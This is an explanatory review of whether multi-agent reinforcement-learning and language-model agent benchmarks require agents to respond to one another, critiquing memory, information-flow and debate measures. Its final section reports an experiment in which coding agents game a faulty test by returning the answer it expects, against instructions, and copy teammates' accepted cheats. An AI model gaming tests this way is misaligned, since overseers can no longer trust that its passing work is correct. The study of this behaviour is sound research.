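The table shows how many scenarios in each suite passed each test. SMAX is the fast imitation of StarCraft, with maps in the style of SMAC and SMACv2.

| Suite | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
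| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **Total** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

Only the Multi-Particle Environments (MPE), a set of simple tasks in which agents move around a plane, passed every test. In the Speaker–Listener task, a speaker that can't move sees the goal, and a listener that can move learns about the goal only from the speaker's messages. As in the game where only one agent can see the lamp, a high score requires the listener to respond to the speaker. Speaker–Listener had the largest memory gap, at 14.84 points, and the highest directed information. The memory gap was 2.50 points in Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks without sending messages.

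Memory gave a reliable advantage in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). History–action relevance was above its shuffled baseline in all 37. Tessera and colleagues take this to mean that agents often track the past without benefiting from it, and they conclude that success in most of these scenarios does not require meaningful use of history.

This conclusion is reasonable for the algorithms they tested, but the results don't fully establish it for the tasks themselves. An agent can always ignore its memory, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best without. Yet in Asymmetric Advantages, one of the original Overcooked kitchens, agents with memory typically scored 220 points less than agents without it, the equivalent of eleven soups. That difference must come from training. If memory makes agents this much harder to train, the difficulty could also hide a real need for memory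 in other kitchens.

A positive memory gap isn't evidence against scripts either, because a recurrent network can use its memory to keep track of the time step. Among the original StarCraft maps in SMAX, the gap was largest on 2s3z (1.24) and 3s5z (1.17). In SMAC itself, Ellis and colleagues had found that blind agents with access to the time step won as often as sighted ones on both maps. The gap was much smaller on 5m_vs_6m (0.36), 3s5z_vs_3s6z (0.34) and 6h_vs_8z (0.17), where blind agents had failed. These maps are harder, which may have limited how well agents could do with or without memory. But we would expect the opposite pattern if memory helped most where scripts don't work. To test whether recurrent agents are using memory to track time, researchers could add the time step to the memoryless agents' observations and measure how much the gap shrinks.

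The result for OvercookedV2 is surprising, since some of its kitchens require a cook to work out what a partner's signals mean from earlier deliveries. In the two Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens, the gaps were −2.5 and 0.9 points. However, the audit tested agents only with the partners they had trained with, who can settle on a code during training and don't need to work one out in the game. These kitchens may well require memory when the cooks are strangers.

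### Does Hanabi require memory?

In the audit, memory raised the two-player Hanabi score by only 0.28 points out of 25, which was not significant, even though players have to work out their own cards from hints. Scores in the 2025 experiments were also nearly identical with and without memory.

Tessera and colleagues note that the agents in these experiments could see the entire discard pile, not just its top card, so they didn't have to remember which cards were gone. Agents that saw only part of the pile might have had to rely more on memory.

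In the audit, Tessera and colleagues attribute the result to IPPO and MAPPO not making good use of a recurrent network in this game. The result shows that agents can reach the baselines' level in this version of Hanabi without memory, but a stronger learner might use memory to play at a higher level.

Hanabi's failure on action coupling has a simpler explanation. Players take turns, so they have no simultaneous choices to coordinate.

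### Private information in Overcooked

Tessera and colleagues found private information flow in 20% of Overcooked scenarios and 82% of OvercookedV2 scenarios. Gessler and colleagues had added hidden recipes to OvercookedV2 so that one cook would know something the other needed. Tessera and colleagues see the increase as confirmation that their measure works.

The two results are not directly comparable. The original kitchens had only two chances to pass, because the researchers ran only IPPO there, while the OvercookedV2 kitchens had four. The 11 OvercookedV2 scenarios also include the five original layouts, which were not designed around a hidden recipe. Only six of the scenarios are new kitchens and nine passed, so at least three of the original layouts must have passed.

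It is fairer to compare the estimates for a single set-up, IPPO without memory. These averaged 0.04 in the five original kitchens, 0.06 in the same layouts within OvercookedV2, and 0.09 in the six new kitchens. The average still rises, but much less dramatically than from 20% to 82%.

A more basic problem with private information flow is that its exact value is zero in every Dec-POMDP, however much the agents respond to each other. An agent chooses its action using only its own history and current observation, plus perhaps some private randomness, so a teammate's records cannot improve a prediction that already uses that history and observation.

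In the game where only one agent sees the lamp, the other copies its moves. If we know that the copier has just seen its partner play L, we know that it will play L too, and we learn nothing more from the lamp. Similarly, a Hanabi player learns about its cards from its partner's hints, but the measure no longer counts those hints once they are part of the player's own history. This may be why Hanabi failed the test even though its players depend on each other for information.

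A positive estimate must then come from the estimation method. Grouping similar situations loses some detail about what an agent has seen, and its teammate's records can supply some of that detail. Shuffling doesn't correct this error because it breaks the link between actions and observations altogether.

The audit's own figures show how large the error can be. An agent without memory cannot use its past, so its history–action relevance should also be exactly zero. But the estimates for memoryless IPPO agents were between 0.10 and 0.17 in the original Overcooked kitchens and 0.46 for a MABrax robot called Ant. The memoryless Ant agents had an estimated private information flow of 0.50, compared with 0.01 for Ant agents with memory.

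Estimates can also vary greatly between studies. Tessera and colleagues (2025) put the mutual information between observations and actions in Hanabi at 69% of its maximum, while the audit's estimates are between 10% and 14%. The audit divides by the entropy of the actions that agents took, which cannot exceed the theoretical maximum for the game, so its percentages should have been higher.

The increase in OvercookedV2 may still reflect a real difference between the kitchens, such as how much one cook's situation reveals about the other's. But it doesn't show that the uninformed cook used what its partner knew. Gessler and colleagues found better evidence of that in recordings where they saw agents signal with ingredients.

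### Scripts that pass the tests

Action coupling and directed information can be positive even without estimation error, but they don't distinguish a response from a shared script. Suppose Alice and Bob are blind agents with memory, and both alternate between L and R. Each plays L half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's move at a randomly chosen step. Knowing Bob's move removes all of it. The action coupling is therefore 1 bit, the highest possible value, although the agents share only a clock and have no information about each other.

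All five original Overcooked kitchens passed the coupling test with normalised values of only 0.01 or 0.02, meaning that knowing one cook's action removed 1% or 2% of the uncertainty about the other's. For the memoryless agents, even this must be an estimation error, because their actions depend only on their current observations, which the measure already accounts for.

Directed information looks at the order of events, so it might seem better at detecting a response. Now let Alice repeat LLLR and Bob repeat LLRL, and suppose that we keep track of only one past move by each agent:

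| Step in the cycle | Alice's last move | Bob's last move | Alice's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L | L |
| 2 | L | L | L |
| 3 | L | L | L |
| 4 | L | R | R |

After playing R, Alice always plays L. After playing L, she plays L again two times out of three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Her last move is L three quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits. Bob's last move removes all of this uncertainty, because Alice plays R only when Bob has just played R. The directed information from Bob to Alice is about 0.69 bits, or 1 on the normalised scale. From Alice to Bob, it is 0.19 bits. An analyst could easily conclude that Bob leads and Alice follows, even though both are replaying scripts.

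By comparison, the copier in the ten-round lamp game learns the letter from its partner's first move. That gives it 1 bit of information in the second round and nothing new afterward, so the directed information averages 0.1 bits per round. A real response can therefore have a much lower value than a pair of scripts.

*Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020), a paper on groups that move together, explains that when two time series are synchronised, the past of one can predict the future of the other just as well as the other's own past can. It would be wrong to attribute this to information flowing between them.

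Shuffling does not control for a shared clock. If we shuffle Alice's and Bob's moves separately, Bob's last move no longer helps predict Alice's next one, and in a long episode the directed information falls almost to zero. The original 0.69 bits is far above this baseline, so the scripts pass the test. Shuffling destroys the timing of the scripts as well as any genuine response, so the test can show that the agents' moves are related, but not why.

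A better baseline would pair Alice's moves from one episode with Bob's moves from another, leaving both in their original order. The scripts run the same way every time, so the directed information would still be 0.69 bits and the scripts would fail the test. Tracking more moves would also help in this case, because Alice's last three moves always reveal her next one and Bob's moves would add nothing. The audit's histories generally contain more than one move, but the same error can arise whenever they don't show an agent's place in its script.

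Neither remedy works if the agents share a signal that changes unpredictably. Suppose a lamp shows L or R at random each round, Bob sees each letter one round before Alice does, and both play the letter they see. Bob's last move then always predicts Alice's next one, which her own history can't. The directed information from Bob to Alice is about 1 bit per round, even though Alice responds only to the lamp. Pairing moves from different episodes would remove this information from the baseline but not from the real data.

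In both cases, we can tell whether Alice is copying Bob by changing what he does. If she were copying him, her next move would change too. But she still plays R at the fourth step of the cycle when we make Bob play L instead of R at the third, and she still follows the lamp when we make him ignore it. Bob's moves predicted hers only because the clock or the lamp determined both.

Pairwise statistics can also miss a player's response to its teammates. Transfer entropy measures how much one series' past improves predictions of another beyond what the other's own past provides, and directed information is essentially a sum of such terms. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example in which two series are independent coin tosses and a third depends on whether their previous tosses matched. In a game, this could be a player that chooses L if its two teammates made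 the same move and R if they didn't. Either teammate's move alone doesn't help predict the player's choice, so the transfer entropy from each is zero. Changing one teammate's move while keeping the other's fixed would reveal the response.

Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics describe what particular algorithms learned, not what a task requires, and that a different algorithm might give different results. They advise caution with borderline cases and do not treat the diagnostics as strict pass-or-fail tests. They also say that the measures capture statistical dependence, not causation, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that directed information above the baseline indicates "genuine causal influence". The memory gap is the most dependable of the six diagnostics because it compares scores directly, but it does not show whether agents use memory to track their partners,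 their surroundings or the time.

### Football, foraging and Melting Pot

Neither the audit nor the 2025 paper covers three other major suites: Google Research Football, level-based foraging and Melting Pot.

In Google Research Football, agents control players in a simulated football game, either in full matches or in short drills such as corner kicks. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) recommends it partly because it involves much more chance than SMAC, which should make fixed scripts less effective. But the paper's standard observations include the position and movement of every player and the ball. In the drills used in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all agents receive the same global observation, apart from their own identity.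 In these versions, teammates all have the same information about the pitch, so there is no meaningful partial observability.

Players that see everything can still benefit from responding to one another. In the corner-kick drill, Song and colleagues' best method, in which one network chooses the whole team's actions, won 71% of the time. Policy gradient methods with separate decisions won between 48% and 60%. Making decisions jointly may have helped, though the researchers suggest that the network's design was responsible. A blind training run, or one that hid only the teammates, would be more informative.

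Level-based foraging is a grid game in which some items are too heavy for one agent to collect. Collecting these items requires cooperation in Zhang and Kambhampati's sense, but it doesn't necessarily require agents to respond to their teammates. If two agents can see the same item and both have learned to go to the nearest heavy one, they can meet there without paying attention to each other.

Melting Pot already tests agents with unfamiliar partners, so a script learned with one's own team is less likely to work. However, a skilled partner can earn the points by itself. For the cooking game Collaborative Cooking: Passable, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports scores with two groups of test partners. The best trained agents scored 252.7 with one group and 108.9 with the other, while random agents scored 247.8 and 108.8. The trained agents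 scored zero when they played with copies of themselves. The comparison with random agents is enough to show that the partners earned almost all the reward.

A 2023 contest used four other Melting Pot games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the final round, in which entries from 23 teams faced 51 new scenarios. Each scenario mixed copies of the entry with unfamiliar "background" players. The winning entry was a set of hand-written policies, each tailored to one game. The policies distinguished teammates from background players, searched for routes and avoided places where an enemy might attack. Because they reacted to other players in these ways, they were not scripts in the sense used here.

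The contest counted only the rewards of an entry's own agents, so an entry could score high without cooperating with the unfamiliar background players. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring entries often left those players with low rewards. In one recording, two agents from the same entry, apparently coordinating well, killed the only background player and then shared its territory.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate the entries' social abilities from their general competence. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and estimated an ability θ for each one, along with a "base chance" ρ for when a label does not apply. The expected score is a product of seven factors:

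expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario calls for ability j, and ρ if it doesn't

High-scoring entries had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation made no difference. But the formula may partly explain this pattern. Many labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the base chance ρ appears several times in most of the products and largely determines an entry's average score. In a scenario with no labels, the expected score is ρ⁷, which is 0.70 if ρ is 0.95 and 0.48 if ρ is 0.90. High-scoring entries would therefore tend to have high base chances even if they were also good at cooperating.

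The estimates of individual abilities are more informative, because the formula doesn't force them to be inversely related to the overall ranking. Some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions than some high-scoring ones.

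## Do benchmarks for language-model agents require them to interact?

The trained game agents discussed so far begin with no knowledge of their task and choose from a short list of moves. Agents built on language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, talk to each other in ordinary language. They may already know the task, because games, puzzles and programming problems appear in their training text. A designer often gives them roles, such as programmer and tester, and decides who passes work to whom.

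This creates two new kinds of script. An agent may recall a familiar game or its solution from training text and act on it without paying attention to its partner. Or the designer's workflow may run the same way whatever the agents say. Suppose a planner always writes a plan, a programmer writes code, and a tester then checks it. If the programmer would write much the same code after reading a different plan, the planner contributes nothing, even if it words each plan differently.

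Many teams also consist of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Two copies playing the L/R game might both start with L and match in every round without responding to each other. This tendency hurts a team whose members need to do different things.

### Giving one agent the team's budget

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed research on training teams of language models and found that most of the benchmarks covered record only task success, including popular tests of coding and web browsing such as SWE-Bench and WebArena. Zhang selected the survey's 84 works by hand, and only 18 are benchmarks, so the finding is not an estimate for the whole field.

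When a benchmark records only success, a team may score higher than a single agent simply because it usually does more computing and makes more attempts. Zhang recommends that benchmarks also report the time saved by working in parallel, the quality of collaboration and the communication overhead. No open benchmark in the survey covers all of these. These measures would be useful, but a large speed-up is not evidence of interaction, because a team can save the most time when its members don't need each other.

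A fairer comparison gives one agent, or several agents that never communicate, as much computation as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies this way. A team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote among several independent answers. Only 15 of those 53 advantages had been clearly larger than chance variation. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion of advantages that disappear may be lower in the wider literature.

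One of the nine, a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, shows how much the baseline matters. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated the question were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the debaters' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. The gain over a single answer therefore came from having five answers, and discussion reduced it.

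Counting agents or answers can still understate the cost of a debate, because the agents have to read as well as write. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers before each new round, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the proportion of tokens in a single answer that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents and three rounds, k = 15 + 40r. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, such a debate cost as much as about 22 independent answers. It was right on 56.7% of 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with an estimated 58.1% for voting at the same cost. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dates from 2024.

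*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several steps of reasoning, using models from three families. With the number of thinking tokens held constant, single agents matched or outperformed teams. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the teams were ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons and 0.7 percentage points behind on average.

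There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, S the material that all the agents can see, and M everything they say to each other. If no agent has relevant information of its own, then

I(Y ; M | S) = 0

because the agents can only produce messages from what they already have. Discussion can't add information about the answer. It can still help a model that has not made full use of the material, but so can letting one agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela accordingly predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its material poorly, for example because there is too much of it. A team may then be worth having because it divides the reading, even if its members hardly need to respond to each other.

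### Changing what the messages say

Researchers can test whether agents use each other's messages by interfering with those messages. Reading the messages alone is not enough, as Lowe, Foerster and colleagues explained in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). They distinguished positive signalling, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. In simple games, they found agents whose messages revealed their next moves but had no effect on their partners. A team can therefore produce a transcript full of accurate, relevant messages even when no agent uses them.

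Deleting the messages is the obvious test of listening, but it changes several things at once. The receiver loses the information, but it also has less text to read and may interpret the silence as a sign that something is wrong. Other replacements separate these effects:

| The receiver gets | What a comparison with the real message tests |
|---|---|
| no message | whether it matters that a message arrives |
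| neutral text in the same format | whether the message matters beyond its presence and form |
| a message about another problem | whether information about this problem matters |
| a message that the receiver wrote itself | whether a separate sender adds anything |

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses the first two replacements to study the safety of agents that use software tools. It holds the sender's work fixed, changes only what the receiver gets, and checks what the receiver did rather than what it wrote. Its tasks are synthetic and involve a single action. Withholding a message may make a team look safer only because the receiver can no longer finish the task, so the study checks task completion as well as rule-breaking.

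The same issue arises when agents exchange their networks' internal numbers instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares these messages with controlled replacements and concludes that overall performance does not show how the communication works. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) notes that a channel's benefit can remain large even when the messages are unrelated to the answer.

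Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found something similar with text. Debaters were hardly more accurate with the real messages (56.7%) than with messages about other questions (55.0%). They still influenced each other, since all five ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Splitting the facts among the agents

A benchmark can make communication necessary by giving each agent information that the others need. Psychologists have long done this with human groups in "hidden-profile" tasks, where the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and the facts only individual members know point to the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses this design in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks.

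In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
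- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts suggest that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is blocked. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road. The agents do not know that their information differs.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best team, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for individuals with all the facts.

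Li and colleagues built part of the gap into the benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the team kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed before discussion. The more important result is how much discussion can narrow the gap. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be a poor guide to current models.

The average of 30.1% is also hard to interpret. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time in a task with three options, but agents start below that because the shared facts mislead them. Anything that makes them change their answers could therefore raise their score, even if they exchange no information.

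Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile experiment suggests this can happen. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four options. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of six criteria that favoured the right option.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Debate with messages about other problems | 24.8% |
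| Debate with the real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents that do not communicate | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers, at about the cost of the debate | 1.0% |

The debate easily beat a vote with almost the same budget, so it would pass the equal-computation test, but a debate with irrelevant messages did even better. When an agent and all four of its partners named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant. The real messages mostly repeated the shared error, while the irrelevant ones disrupted it. The comparison isn't exact, because the debate with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, but it shows why beating independent agents is not enough to establish that a team has pooled its information.

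HiddenBench provides stronger evidence when its agents must share what they know. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far above what guessing would achieve. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the agents could listen, and their main weakness was signalling.

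A gentler intervention also worked well. Over two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0%, and two Gemini models scored 72.7% and 74.3%. Telling the agents to criticise the leading option helps them somewhat, because that option is usually wrong in these tasks. But with three options, rejecting it and guessing between the other two would be right only half the time, so the agents probably used the facts as well.

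This procedure and forced sharing are both fixed workflows, in which the designer decides when agents speak and roughly what they contribute. The final choice still depends on what the partners know, so the result isn't a script in the relevant sense. An agent that ignored its partners' facts would usually fail.

Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on three tasks. Adding an agent whose job was to disagree raised it from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion seemed to help larger groups less, improving accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven. However, groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and groups of seven had only five tasks.

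### Can a fixed rule replace conversation?

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests whether agents can share resources when they act at the same time. It is based on the Dining Philosophers, a puzzle from the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. In every step, a philosopher can pick up one fork, put down what it holds or wait. If all five pick up their left fork, none can eat and they are deadlocked.

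With the standard instructions and no messages, the models often got stuck:

| Agents | Games ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance. Random agents probably do well because they rarely all make the same move, whereas five copies of one model easily can. However, GPT-5.2 agents ate about 50% more meals per step than random agents did, so deadlock alone doesn't fully measure performance.

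Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash avoid deadlock. One round of messages before each move made no detectable difference, with deadlock in 86.7% of games. Three rounds eliminated deadlock, and five reduced it to 5%. An instruction to think about what the others would do also reduced it to 5%, without any messages, so some of the benefit of three rounds might have come from extra thinking rather than negotiation. The agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, which shows that their messages were informative but not that the receivers used them. Replacing the messages in the last round with ones from another game would test this.

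A fixed rule that even-numbered philosophers always reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left prevented deadlock just as well, again without messages. Agents that followed this rule ate a combined 0.733 meals per step, compared with 0.557 after three rounds of negotiation.

The philosophers in DPBench don't need to look at the table. The benchmark involves no chance once the agents have chosen their moves, so the earlier argument about scripts applies. If the philosophers are numbered 1 to 5, pairs that do not share a fork can take turns: 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 1, and 5 and 2. Each pair picks up its left forks in one step and its right forks in the next, then eats, while the others wait. Over ten steps, everyone eats twice, an average of one meal per step. This fixed rota outperforms both the negotiating agents and those using the fork rule.

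DPBench can still reveal coordination failures and is useful for comparing ways of organising a team. If a designer can write a reliable rule into the instructions, there is little reason to have the agents talk to each other. But a low deadlock rate doesn't show that the agents respond to each other. To show that, the benchmark would need something like a philosopher whose hunger changes unpredictably and is known only to that philosopher.

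### Games the models may already know

The Dining Philosophers is a standard example in computer science courses, and its solutions are so widely available that the models were almost certainly trained on them. Most of the teams still usually failed without further instructions, so having a solution in the training text evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. But when an agent succeeds at a famous game, it is hard to know whether it worked out what to do or remembered it.

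Several benchmarks rely on famous games. LLM-Coordination, a text-based benchmark by Agashe, Fan and colleagues, includes Hanabi and Overcooked. In its tests, language models did well when sensible actions depended mainly on the surroundings, and less well on questions that required reasoning about a partner's beliefs. The original Overcooked kitchens are a weak test of interaction for language models too, since a single cook can make soup in most of them.

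*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten established games, again including Hanabi and Overcooked, to test 15 models that can interpret images. It separately measured how well the models recognised what was on the screen, predicted other players' next moves and played the games. Scores for playing run from 0 for random moves to 100 for the best available player.

The best model overall, OpenAI's o3, recognised 84.9% of the elements on the screen but predicted only 46.6% of moves, where random guesses got 23.0%. It scored 31.4 when playing, while 26 human participants averaged 62.7. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

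Testing prediction separately from play is a good idea because models that predict moves better do not always play better. In Hanabi, o3 predicted 61.2% of moves correctly and scored 55.8, while Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro predicted only 32.8% but scored 56.7. In some failures, models predicted a player's move using that player's own cards, which the player could not see.

The playing scores come from games with copies of the same model or with conventional game programs, depending on the game, so they don't show how agents would adjust to a different partner. Xu and colleagues also classify their version of Overcooked as deterministic and fully visible to both players, so a script could be enough if the game always starts from the same position.

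Two changes would help to detect recalled solutions. Designers could keep the rules but change the story, for example by turning the philosophers into mechanics who share tools. An agent that understands the rules should play the same way. Designers could also keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that the well-known solution is wrong. For example, agents in the L/R game might score a point only if their choices differ, in which case an agent that has merely recognised a matching game will keep trying to match.

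Hasan and BusiReddyGari cite a 2025 study in which a model's performance on school math problems collapsed after cosmetic changes. That is a reason to test agents on cosmetically changed games too. But an agent that passes may still not be responding to its partner, since it could solve a new game correctly with a strategy that ignores the other players.

### Ten guessers who cannot talk

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for coordination in a game where agents exchange no messages. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know what the others chose or how many others there are.

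Identical agents usually cannot win. Suppose the target is 243 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They each choose 25 first, for a total of 250, which is too high. In the following rounds they each choose 12, 18, 21, 23 and then 24, but even 24 gives a total of only 240. Ten identical choices always add up to a multiple of ten, so some agents must choose higher numbers than others to reach 243.

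Riedl gave each group of GPT-4.1 agents one of three prompts, with 200 groups per prompt. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second added a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third included a persona and asked the agents to consider what the others might choose and to complement them.

To look for structure in the group, Riedl used measures of information related to those applied to trained game agents. One of them asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately. If Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's contribution, the measure is

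S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Another looks for information about two agents' next choices that is available only from their current choices taken together.

All the agents receive the same feedback, so their choices may be related even if they ignore each other. Riedl used several controls to address this. One swaps choices between agents within each round, which removes any stable roles. Another rearranges blocks of rounds, which removes the order of events. Scoring above the second control is not strong evidence of coordination, because agents that independently follow the feedback also produce an orderly sequence.

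A better control compares the groups with simulated agents that halve the range. Riedl removed what this simulation could predict and looked for structure in the remainder. In one version of the analysis that sorted the data into three levels, only the groups asked to think about others showed significant structure (p = 0.025). The p-values for the plain and persona prompts were 0.999 and 0.896.

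The result is fragile, however. When Riedl removed a simple time trend instead, still using three levels, the pattern reversed. The plain and persona groups passed, and the groups asked to think about others failed (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes this failure to sparse data and considers the simulated agents a stricter test. Other measures support an effect of the prompt. For example, the choices of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt asked agents to think about others. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

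Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment is good evidence that instructions can change how a group behaves, but it is weaker evidence that agents respond to particular partners. An agent's only information about the others is the phrase "too high" or "too low", and two very different sets of partners can produce the same feedback. Replacing one agent with a program that always chooses 50 would not be enough to show that the others respond to their partners, since agents that simply halve the range would also change their choices. The test would have to show that real agents compensate in ways that simulated range-halving agents do not.

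### When a teammate cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) changed a teammate's behaviour directly and measured the reaction. Its 17 experiments used recent models and about 20,000 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

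The altered test also limits how much memorization helps agents. An agent that recalls a correct solution from its training text will fail the faulty test, so it must fit its program to the test to pass.

Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. In one experiment with live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the teammate's influence, because some problems may simply be easier to cheat on. In other experiments, Vaid planted the cheats, so that the record was the only difference:

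| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The 44% in the first row is far higher than the 7% of Luna agents that cheated when they worked alone. Most of the difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record whose instructions left it out. Comparing teams with single agents without controlling for this sentence would have made its effect look like an effect of teamwork.

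Whether a cheat came from a teammate seems to have mattered less to the agents than the example itself and the system's approval. When Vaid gave single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Saying that an accepted teammate had written it made no further difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, but 72 of 84 also did so when they believed it was their own earlier attempt. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the approval.

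The agents still responded to a partner, but this required little of them, as when a StarCraft soldier attacks an enemy because a teammate has wounded that enemy.

The agents also responded to what their teammates wrote in a chat. In an experiment where the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message from the cheater recommending the method left the number almost unchanged, at 53. A message from an honest agent warning about the faulty test reduced it to 18. Both conditions added a message, so the difference must come from what the messages said.

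Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Only the planted cheater was placed at random, so this comparison is less reliable than those with planted records. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

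None of these tasks required teamwork, because each agent had its own copy of the problem and could write a correct program or report the faulty test without help. Agents can therefore respond strongly to one another even when a task does not require it, and responding does not always improve their work. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat as the other models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

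## When learning algorithms keep prices high, are they colluding?

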